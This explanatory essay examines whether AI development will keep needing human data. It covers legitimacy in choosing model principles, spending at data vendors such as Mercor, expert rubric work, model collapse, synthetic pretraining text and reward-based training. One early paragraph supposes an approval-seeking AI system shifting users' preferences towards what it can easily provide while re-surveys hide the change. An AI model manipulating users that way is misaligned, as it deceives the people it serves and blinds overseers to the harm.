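People could decide what models are for and let AI judge whether each output meets the standard. Gabriel contrasts an AI that continuously collects and combines everyone's preferences with people choosing principles through discussion and voting. Continuous collection needs human data indefinitely. It also faces the problem, identified by the economist Kenneth Arrow, that every rule for combining people's rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness. Choosing principles, perhaps as a written constitution for the model, needs people only occasionally.

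For Gabriel, another advantage of voting is that it can give principles legitimacy. Even a rule with excellent reasons behind it binds people differently once they have actively endorsed it. AI can't supply this legitimacy by predicting how people would vote, even if the prediction is perfect, because the people haven't actually voted.

Predicting what people would agree to could still reduce how often they need to be asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems might follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated, which would save much of the time and effort of real negotiations. This seems reasonable for filling gaps in an agreement that people have already made, but if hypothetical agreement replaced every real one, nobody would have endorsed the norms that the systems follow.

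People would also have to revisit their judgements. Preferences change as people learn, reflect and adapt to their circumstances, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI should keep adjusting to a society's norms. Gabriel argues that because earlier generations accepted serious injustices, it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality. Judgements collected in 2026 could therefore become a poor guide, even if all of them were sincere and careful.

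New judgements also have a weakness, because models can influence the people who make them. A system that tries to satisfy its users' current preferences may learn to shift those preferences towards whatever it can easily provide. Its approval ratings would rise, and asking the users again would confirm that they were satisfied without revealing that the system had changed their preferences. So people need to be able to form their views independently of the model, as well as be asked for them.

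General principles also leave hard cases. Gabriel cites the complaint that codes of AI ethics use words such as "fair" and "dignity" to cover up real disagreement. Suppose AI makes ten million decisions a year under an agreed set of principles, and one in a thousand raises a question the principles don't answer. People would then have 10,000 cases a year to settle. That number would fall if each ruling also settled similar future cases, but it might not if AI kept creating new kinds of situation. People would then have to keep making rulings instead of occasionally revising the principles, though still on only 0.1% of the decisions.

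AI research could still be fully automated despite this, since human researchers also work towards goals that funders, customers and governments help to set. It is less clear that the research would be fully automated if company staff decide what counts as good behaviour and then judge whether each new model shows it, because choosing what to measure is part of research. Either way, a more capable model could replace the bankers who record demonstrations, but greater ability would not give it the right to decide what a model is for, because that right doesn't depend on knowing more than the model does.

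## What AI companies pay people for, and what the spending shows

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on new human data. This spending is evidence of what models can't yet learn without people, but weaker evidence of how long they will need people to learn it.

### What the vendors earn

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits professionals to write training data and tests for AI companies. The Information, a technology news site that saw the company's financial documents, reported in July that Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which puts the 2025 figure at about $360 million. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

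Mercor passes on about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of the same documents. Figures from other reports roughly agree. In August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story, put the payments at more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, or about $1.5 billion over a year. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, gives the company's own figure for its annualised revenue at the time as $2 billion, two thirds of which would be $1.3 billion. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is higher than calendar-year revenue. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October,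 up from $760 million at the end of 2025.

Surge AI, an older rival, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes figure repeated in Nguyen's *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (2025). Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025. Scale AI, once the best-known company in the business, reportedly took in $870 million in 2024, according to *Feeding the machine*. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, according to Palazzolo and Weinberg's *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*. Many AI companies stopped working with Scale after that, and TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes Mercor as a clear beneficiary. Some of Mercor's growth therefore came from customers who were already buying human data elsewhere.

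Two smaller vendors are growing quickly by selling different products. Snorkel AI (2026) announced in September that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. It sells finished datasets and RL environments instead of charging for experts' hours, and its annualised revenue has passed $350 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier, according to 張 (2026), in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*. OOAK, a Paris start-up, sells AI companies real business records for training agents. Its annualised revenue has passed $100 million, Dina (2026) reported on 1 December in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*. Employees wrote those records as part of their ordinary jobs, so OOAK's customers are paying largely for existing human data, and its revenue is little evidence of demand for new human work.

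### What the developers spend

*Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, September 2025) put each leading AI company's spending on data annotation at roughly $1 billion a year. 張 gives the same figure a year later and credits it to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The figure looks somewhat high for 2025. Surge and Mercor together took in about $1.8 billion that year, so if four developers had each spent $1 billion, more than half of the money would have had to go to Scale and smaller vendors. The figure may now be too low, since Mercor alone would receive $2.7 billion a year from model developers at October's rate if they still provide 91% of its revenue.

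Chinese developers buy from the same vendors. Forbes reported that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, an average of about $83 million each. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* explains that the estimate came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers labelling services in general, with no separate amount for RL environments.

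Payments to vendors also leave out data work by a developer's own staff. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article by 硅星人 on the Chinese data business, cites an unnamed source who said that nine tenths of the researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek do work related to data. Research teams at such companies sometimes label data themselves while they wait for computing time.

AI companies spend much less on human data than on compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, five times the $1 billion figure for data, and compute budgets have grown since. The hypothetical laboratory used earlier to calculate capital share has a compute budget of $20 billion, which is twenty times the data figure. If the guesses are right that making data takes about 20% of AI companies' computing power, that laboratory would spend $4 billion on compute to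 produce data, compared with $1 billion on people to produce it.

Pay varies widely. In October recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Surge's platform has paid around $30 an hour. The advertised rates are a poor guide to what most people earn, because $4 million a day among 30,000 contractors is an average of $133 each, equal to 20 minutes at the attorney's rate or between four and five hours at $30.

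### From stop signs to simulated offices

Data work used to need little expertise. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人 that early workers sorted spam and marked stop signs in pictures for self-driving cars. Later, annotators chose the better of two chatbot answers. *Feeding the machine* calls such preferences a crude signal. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers, chatbots trained on these ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception because code can be checked automatically. AI companies set out to create similar checks for other professions, and have paid experts billions of dollars to write down what counts as doing a job well.

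One of those workers, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, was a journalist and then a content marketer before ChatGPT took over her work. Mercor's AI recruiter interviewed her, and after she had signed a contract and agreed to monitoring software on her computer, she joined a project with several hundred other people. Each task had four stages:

1. Katya wrote a prompt of the kind a user might type.
2. She wrote the ideal answer, which workers call the "golden output".
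3. She wrote a detailed rubric based on that answer.
4. Other workers further down the line reviewed what she had written.

If the prompt asked for an email announcing a bakery's new opening hours, the rubric might require the email to give the correct hours and starting date, stay under 100 words and promise nothing the request didn't mention. Each of Katya's tasks took several hours. Nobody told her whose model she was helping to train, and the project stopped two days after she joined.

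On a later project, Katya had to do the same work for $8 an hour less, and she also had to write prompts that the model would fail. Workers call these prompts "stumpers", and they get harder to write as models improve. A retail specialist on another project was at first allowed eight hours for each one, then five, then three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompts harder. Data companies forbid this because their customers are paying for human expertise, but they struggle to detect it. Some of the data developers buy as human is therefore partly synthetic. Snorkel openly combines human and synthetic data. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects people to have a part in all the data that AI companies use for the foreseeable future, and all of it to need automation too.

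The most elaborate projects simulate whole workplaces. Mercor gives a team of lawyers, bankers or consultants email accounts, calendars and chat, and has them act out their jobs until they produce a hundred or more documents. In one case they played the staff of a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team used the documents to write tasks that the model would fail, along with new rubrics and ideal answers.

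硅星人 gives the example of a task in which a manager writes only that he wants to go to Shanghai next week to see someone. The model has to work out from emails and a calendar who the person is and when they could meet, and then book the trip. The vendor supplies a working mailbox, calendar and booking system, which must respond to whatever the model does and reset before the next attempt. Experts also write the scoring conditions, sometimes more than a hundred for one task. Chinese buyers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for a single record of a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a piece of office work.

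### Buying skills one at a time

Dwarkesh Patel, like Tom Reed, sees the market for such data as a sign that models generalise poorly. A new employee who has used one booking system can usually manage another without practising on every screen, but developers pay for models to practise in each program and profession.

The pattern of buying fits this argument. According to 硅星人, OpenAI and Anthropic buy data for one field after another, including finance, law, cybersecurity and science, roughly in order of economic value. A vendor that has supplied data on one branch of law has to find another branch for its next order. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with work on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. Mercor estimates that leading developers have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need,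 but it sells data and so has an incentive to overstate the remaining need.

But a developer wouldn't pay twice for the same legal tasks however well its model generalised, so an order for tasks from a new branch of law doesn't show how much the first branch helped. A developer might also pay for a skill that its next model would have picked up anyway, just to have it sooner. If a bank will sign a contract this year with whichever company has the best model for finance, getting the skill six months earlier may be worth a few million dollars of data.

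Patel's inference is therefore reasonable but not conclusive. Patel himself still expects AI to automate its own research despite this weakness.

### When people do the last step

Spending on people can also rise just before machines replace them. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb show how in their model of O-ring automation, where a product's quality is the quality of each step multiplied together, so one bad step spoils the whole product. When machines take over some of the steps, workers have more time for the others and do them better.

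For example, suppose a product takes three steps, a worker has six hours in total, and a perfect product is worth $1,000. The quality of each step done by hand is the hours spent on it divided by six. A machine does any step it can manage at a quality of 0.5.

| Steps done by machine | Quality of the three steps | Value of the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33 | $37 |
| One | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | $125 |
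| Two | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 | $250 |
| Three | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | $125 |

As long as no machine can do the last step, the company cannot make the product without the worker, so the most it would pay for her six hours, ignoring the cost of the machines, rises from $37 to $250 as automation advances. Once a machine can do the last step at a quality of 0.5, the company can make a $125 product without her, so her work is worth only the other $125. If the machine's quality on that step reaches 1, her work is worth nothing. The company could not have predicted this drop from her rising pay alone.

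The example doesn't describe Katya's project well, because people wrote the prompt, the answer and the rubric and then reviewed them all. It fits better if the product is a new AI model and supplying human data is one of the last steps in which people are essential. As AI takes over the coding and the experiments, good data becomes worth more to the developer, which could help explain why a lawyer is paid $400 an hour. Pay on Katya's projects can fall even as the work becomes more valuable, because hiring of graduates is weak and vendors have plenty of applicants.

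Still, the O-ring model shows only that high spending is compatible with approaching automation. Spending would rise in the same way if the remaining step were one that machines never mastered.

### Paying for tests

Some of the money pays for tests, which developers need however well their models generalise. Before a company sells a model to law firms, it has to find out whether the model can do legal work, even if the model learned law without any commissioned examples. Foody describes evaluations as a main part of Mercor's business, and Mercor builds them from its customers' own procedures.

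Mercor does not publish how much of its revenue comes from training and how much from testing, but one of its projects gives a rough idea. EconoTimes reports that specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a Chinese model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and that Mercor measured the result on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks. About a fifth of the 2,408 tasks were for testing. The proportion would be higher for a developer that only wanted to compare models, and a test can be used for years if nobody trains on it.

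### Cost per unit of capability

Total spending doesn't show whether each skill is getting cheaper to teach, because developers could respond to lower prices by teaching more skills. For example, a developer that pays $50 million for data on each of 20 occupations spends $1 billion. If better learning methods halved the price per occupation, it might cover 80 occupations and spend $2 billion.

The cost of human data per unit of capability gained would be more informative. In Mercor's project, the share of test tasks that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, a gain of 11.2 percentage points, or one point per 172 training tasks. If each task cost $1,500, each point would cost about $260,000. This is one result from a company advertising its product, and the benchmark tested the kind of work Mercor had trained the model to do. To learn how well the training generalises,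 a developer would also have to measure the gain in fields for which it had bought no data.

If Patel is right, developers should need about as many examples for the twentieth profession as for the first, and training a model on law should do little to improve its accounting. If models are instead learning to generalise, each new profession should need fewer examples, and tests should make up a growing share of what developers buy. Developers would have to compare fields at a similar level of skill, since the last few points on any test usually take more examples to gain than the first.

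The O-ring account instead predicts that each item will require fewer human hours, that each remaining hour will become more valuable, and that demand will then fall abruptly. Mercor's forecasts fit the first of these predictions. According to 茄子, Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 27% in 2025 to 56% in 2030. Contractors' share of each dollar of revenue would then fall from at most 73 cents to at most 44. But Mercor could also achieve this by selling the same dataset to several customers, which would reduce the human hours behind each sale without automating any of them.

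Mercor also expects foundation model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. If Mercor's total revenue nearly tripled, those companies could still pay it as much as they do now, so the forecast doesn't imply that they will need less human data.

Developers are better placed than outsiders to make these measurements. 硅星人 reports that AI companies have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to run ablations, which compare a model trained with a dataset to one trained without it. They have stopped buying from some vendors whose data turned out to be poor.

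## Whether AI-written text can replace new human text in pretraining

Commissioned data is a very small part of a language model's training data. Most pretraining text is ordinary human writing, and if that runs short, only models can generate text fast enough to cover the shortfall.

### The supply of human text

In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up the high-quality part of public human-written text by 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the date for using up the public stock to about 2028, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 2026 and 2032. The researchers had raised their estimate of the usable stock from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, after experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can produce a better model than hand-picked books and papers, and that text can be repeated several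 times in training with little loss in performance.

The new estimate starts from Google's index of about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure raises the median to 510 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, and that training on it repeatedly is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. A fifth of 510 trillion, multiplied by three, is about 300 trillion. The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 330 trillion in 2028.

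The first forecast date passed without a halt, and models have improved greatly since. The period covered by the second forecast has now begun, but published figures are too vague to show how much of the stock the leading developers use. Anthropic's figure of more than 10 trillion tokens for Claude Opus 5 is only a lower limit. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, and at that rate 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would become 300 trillion by about the end of 2026.

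So far, shortages have appeared in particular kinds of text, such as the mathematical web pages that the Olmo 3 team had to repeat in training. Filters can reject up to 90% of the raw text in Common Crawl, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), and some developers generate synthetic text to replace what they throw away.

Paying people to fill the gap would be prohibitively expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, about as much as Common Crawl holds, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, about half that rate. However, synthetic text may not contain what the next model needs to learn.

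### How repeated copying loses variety

Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety and accuracy when each model trains on the output of the one before. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, in which models lose rare material, from a late stage, in which their output varies much less than the original data and hardly resembles it.

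The same thing happens in a much simpler case. Suppose the human data are 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². The "model" is an estimate of their mean and variance, and its synthetic data are 100 new numbers drawn from a normal distribution with the estimated mean and variance. A second model estimates the mean and variance of the new numbers, and so on.

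The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the values that make the observed numbers as probable as possible. It measures the spread of the numbers around their own average. Any sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so the estimated variance is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average, where n is the sample size. After k rounds, the expected variance is

σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k

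With 100 numbers, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. The expected variance falls to 90% of the original after ten rounds and 37% after 100. Most runs lose more than that, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average. After 100 rounds, the median run has about 13% of its original variance.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero, with probability 1, when each variance estimate is multiplied by n/(n − 1), a correction that keeps the average across runs at σ² indefinitely. Random errors multiply from round to round, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of the starting value.

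Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 numbers in place of 100, a hundred rounds reduce the expected variance by only 1%. Suresh and colleagues find something similar for words. If a word occurs m times in the original text, and each model does nothing but copy word frequencies, the chance that the word survives k rounds is at least

1 − exp(−m/k)

A word that occurs ten times has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten rounds, but that minimum falls to 10% after 100 rounds. A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive all 100. A large collection would therefore keep ordinary English for a very long time but lose the names of obscure enzymes and villages.

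Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of training on AI-written text using OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each passage of 64 tokens, trained the next model on the continuations and repeated the process. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, rose from 20 to 28 (lower is better). By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours in response to a prompt about medieval church towers. When each round of training included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

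This was a severe test because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so favours common phrases. The generated text was also not filtered to remove bad passages, and in the version with the larger loss, the training data included none of the original articles.

### Keeping the old text

A developer with a good collection of human text has no reason to delete it after training each model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size for training the next. The models got steadily worse when each new collection replaced the last, but the error stayed level or fell when the researchers added each new collection to all the earlier ones.

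They explain the difference with a linear model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let e be the error of the first model, trained only on real data. The error of the nth model is

- e × n, if new data replace old
- e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if data accumulate

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error has grown by a factor of 100 under replacement and 1.63 under accumulation. The ith batch makes up 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that the result holds with probability 1, not just on average.

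The limit is reassuring about collapse but gives no reason to use synthetic data. In this model, using only the original data would give an error of e, which is lower than 1.64e. Random samples from a model contain no information about the world that wasn't in the model's training data, and they add noise. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites an earlier result that an estimate made from one round of synthetic data has twice the variance of one made from the real data. To improve a model with synthetic text, developers have to do more than sample text at random.

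When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested a model that generates pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even though they kept all the old pictures, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" children's stories in the language experiment, so that experiment shows that a good starting collection protects later models, whoever wrote it.

### How much fresh human text is enough?

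Theoretical studies seem to disagree about whether a small amount of real data can prevent collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) analyses a linear model trained once on a mixture of real and synthetic data. If synthetic data make up a share p of the mixture and contain a persistent error of size c, the model's error levels off at around p²c², however much data the developer adds. Cutting the synthetic share from 10% to 1% would reduce this remaining error a hundredfold but not eliminate it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) also warns that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data isn't enough.

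Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their setup, each round adds a batch that comes partly from people and partly from the current model, and nobody knows which items are which. Each new model fits a bell curve to everything collected so far. They prove that the estimates approach the truth for any fixed share of real data above zero. The share can even shrink towards zero, as long as it does so slowly. When all batches are the same size, the condition is that the sum over all rounds t of

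(real share in round t) / t

grows without limit. A constant share of 1% meets this condition. A share that falls in proportion to 1/t doesn't, because the terms become 1/t² and their sum is finite.

The two results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about errors in the synthetic data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic data are equally bad however long training continues. In the newer analysis, each model's samples improve as its estimates do, so the errors fade. A developer that drew all its synthetic text from one old, flawed model would be closer to the pessimistic case.

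Even in the optimistic case, fresh human data makes progress much faster. Turgeman and Tirer show that learning is as fast as possible while less than half of each batch is synthetic, and slows beyond that point. Their model implies that halving the squared error of the estimated mean requires about 2 times as many total rounds when the synthetic share is below half, but about 32 times as many when it is 90%.

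Filtering can make AI-written text more useful for training, because a good filter adds information that the model lacked. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and a proof checker removes the 600 that are incorrect. The remaining 400 are better than the model's average work, and training on them can improve the model. *Preventing Model Collapse* lists verification and curation among the possible remedies for model collapse.

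Ordinary prose is harder to filter. *SynthSentry* (2026), which tries to detect synthetic text in unlabelled collections, reports that earlier studies describe collapse but give no procedure for deciding whether a particular collection is contaminated. It also describes language models that stay fluent while they lose facts, so a filter that checked only for well-written English would not remove their inaccurate text.

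### Rewriting web pages

Developers make most synthetic pretraining text by giving a model a web page and asking for a clearer version, a set of questions and answers, or a tutorial. Because the facts come from the page, the new text keeps some of the variety that would be lost if the model wrote without a source.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, each on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral-7B to rewrite Common Crawl pages, either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. For comparison, they had the same model write "textbooks" from outlines based on Common Crawl, without closely following any page.

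Mixing one third rewritten pages with two thirds original pages worked best. With larger amounts of data, training on this mix reached a given loss 5 to 10 times as fast as training on the original pages alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on the originals, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

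The speed-up is probably smaller for a developer who already filters web text well. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up low-quality pages, which other methods also do. They judged the models by how well they predicted human writing, which favours training data with plenty of it. Their projections suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text, and the leading models are far larger than any in the study.

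Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used benchmark questions instead. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged the scores over 12 tests. Training on only the original pages, a selection of educational web text, gave a score of 11.82, while training on DCLM, the best of the human web collections they tried, gave 13.77. The table gives the scores after a one-billion-parameter model rewrote the educational pages in four formats.

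| Format | Only rewritten pages | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Training on any of the four rewritten versions, even without original pages, gave better results than training on the pages they came from, so rewriting had made the same human material more useful. Some of the gain comes from the format, since question-and-answer text is good practice for question-and-answer tests. The rewritten formats did worse than DCLM on tests of everyday common sense, but adding original pages recovered much of the loss.

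In these experiments, the best share of synthetic text was 60% to 80%, at least twice the share in the earlier study. The two studies used different measures, which probably explains much of the gap. A developer can use more rewritten text to train a model to answer questions than to train one to predict how people write.

The rewriting model doesn't need to be large. Niklaus and colleagues found that generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters were usually no better than one with a billion, and text from the small one helped even a model six times its size. Variety in the text mattered more than consistent formatting. SmolLM2, a small model, gave complete solutions to only 68% of its mathematics problems, while the equally small Qwen3 followed the format every time. Yet text from SmolLM2 trained better models, apparently because Qwen3's was so repetitive that 7,619 of 10,000 texts began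 in exactly the same way. This loss of variety after a single round of rewriting resembles the early stage of model collapse.

Rewriting can also make usable some pages that filters would reject. A mixture of good original pages and rewritten poor ones scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for good pages alone. If this works at larger scales, the usable stock of text is bigger than Epoch AI's estimate, which excludes most web text.

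Collections written more freely scored lower. SYNTH, a fully synthetic collection from the company Pleias, contains about 80 billion tokens written by models fine-tuned for the task. In Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, it scored 10.03, better than low-quality web pages at 8.83 but well below DCLM. This was a narrow test that used a short training run of a small model, and SYNTH might do better in a longer run or on different tasks.

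### Getting more from a fixed collection

Other methods look for information that ordinary pretraining misses. A model normally learns how words relate within a document but not how one document relates to another. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) tries to use those connections, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) sets out the method in three steps:

1. Find pairs of related documents in the collection, such as the paper that introduced the Transformer and a program that implements it.
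2. Train a model to write one document of a pair when given the other.
3. Apply that model to the whole collection, and add the new documents to the training text.

The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens and compared it with ordinary training that used the same compute. They report that the method helped and that the new documents were more than paraphrases. The model that wrote these documents had learned from the same collection as the model trained on them, so no stronger model was involved. This makes the result better evidence than most that a fixed stock of text can teach a model more than one round of training extracts.

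SynPro, a method described in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), adapts the synthetic text to the model during training. When the model stops improving, the developer retrains the text generator, rewarding it for text that is high in quality, faithful to the human source and useful to the model in its current state. The generator then writes a new batch and training resumes. The faithfulness reward keeps each batch close to what a person wrote, so errors are less likely to build up.

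*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tests a much smaller stock of human text, 200 million tokens from the web. The goal is to train the best possible 300-million-parameter model from it, with no limit on compute. Adding text generated by Llama 3.1 8B reduced the model's loss on real web pages, and adding more reduced it further. But Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many. Some of what those models learned may have reached the small model through the generated text, so the experiment doesn't show that 200 million human tokens were enough.

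The same problem affects most of this research, as the next table shows.

| Study | Human text at the start | Writer of the synthetic text | Had the writer learned from other human text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Unfiltered web pages | Mistral-7B | Yes |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Filtered web pages | Small public models | Yes |
| *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* | 200 million tokens of web pages | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes |
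| *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* | The pretraining collection | A model trained on that collection | No |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, language experiment | None directly | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the small models themselves | Yes, in the case of the GPT models |

A developer that already has the strongest model can't use a stronger one to supply missing facts. It can still have an earlier model rewrite pages, and the success of small generators suggests that this would help. But any gains would have to come from better presentation, filtering and extra computation.

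### Three meanings of replacement

The evidence differs greatly depending on whether a developer hopes to train a model with no human text at all, no new human text, or less new human text than before.

None of these experiments shows that a language model can do without any human text. All the synthetic collections came from human pages, from models trained on human pages, or from both. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaGeometry, which learned from purely synthetic attempts at geometry problems, but the rules of geometry determine what is correct. English consists largely of conventions among the people who speak it, so a model that had never seen any human language couldn't work out what "dog" means, though it could perhaps work out arithmetic.

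This dependence is probably permanent, but it does little to prevent automation, because the text already exists.

Whether models can improve with no new human text matters more. Suppose people stopped publishing tomorrow and an automated company had to continue with the existing text. The results on rewriting and on related documents suggest that its next models could still improve. The company could also train larger networks without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would bring as much improvement as using up to a hundred times more compute to scale networks and data together, before progress levelled off. Later stages of training would add skills that no web page demonstrates, in areas where answers can be checked automatically.

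No one knows how long such progress would last. The pretraining studies used models with at most a few billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues tested only one round of synthetic text. An automated company would go through many rounds, with each model rewriting the training text for the next. The work on accumulation suggests that collapse is unlikely if the company keeps the original text. The gains could still run out, because there may be a limited number of useful ways to rewrite a page. To find out, researchers could freeze a collection of text at some date and train five or six generations of models on it, with each generation writing synthetic text for the next without using outside models.

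The case for needing less new human text is much stronger. If a mixture of one third rewritten pages reaches the same loss with a fifth of the tokens, a developer who would have used 15 trillion tokens of web text needs only 3 trillion, made up of 2 trillion from original pages and 1 trillion from rewritten ones. If rewriting leaves the length of a page unchanged, the rewritten pages require another 1 trillion tokens of human text as source material, so the developer needs 3 trillion tokens of human text in all, or 80% less. A tenfold speed-up would reduce the amount by 90%. These figures come from small models and an unfiltered baseline, so a leading company should expect a smaller reduction, but even halving the amount needed would delay a shortage.

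### New facts about the world

Rewriting old text can't teach a model about events that happened after the text was written. A collection that ends on 31 December 2024 contains forecasts and opinion polls for later elections but no results. Even a million articles written by a model trained on that collection would contain only guesses about the results, and training on them could make the next model more confident in those guesses without giving it any new information.

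The new information has to come from outside the old collection, but it need not take up much space. Adding 100,000 news articles a day, each 1,000 tokens long, would come to about 37 billion tokens a year, or 0.6% of the text in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Models could then restate each article in several forms to make the facts easier to learn. A developer could also leave the facts out of training and let the model look them up when someone asks.

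New information for training doesn't always have to come from a writer. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will eventually need to learn from sensors and real-world experiments to go beyond what people know. A weather station can record a storm, and an automated laboratory can record how a new alloy behaves. Experiments in AI research also produce records, although a new technique would still lack tutorials. But a court's reasons for a ruling, or a patient's account of a drug's side effects, exist only if a person gives them.

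## Whether AI can make its own tasks, demonstrations and grading rules

Rewritten web pages help with pretraining, but most of what companies buy from experts is for later stages of training: tasks to practise on, demonstrations to imitate and grading rules. Models can now supply much of this themselves where a program can check the result. In other fields, they can write tasks and grading rules just as quickly, but their quality is harder to check.

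### Learning from answers that pass a check

In training on verifiable rewards, a model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the answers that score above their average more likely.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way. Each training step used 32 questions and 16 answers to each. An answer with score r counted for

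weight = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in 16 is right, it gets a weight of +3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If 15 are right, each right answer gets +0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.9. Rare results have the largest effect, so a model can learn a lot from one lucky success.

The method needs no demonstrations of how to reach an answer, but it does need questions, a reliable way to check answers, and a model that already answers correctly occasionally.

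The best-known precedent is DeepMind's work on the board game Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, used no human games, and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. Even when two players move at random, one of them wins, so Go provided a useful score from the first game. But a language model that wrote random tokens would never solve a competition problem, so all its attempts would score zero and it would learn nothing.

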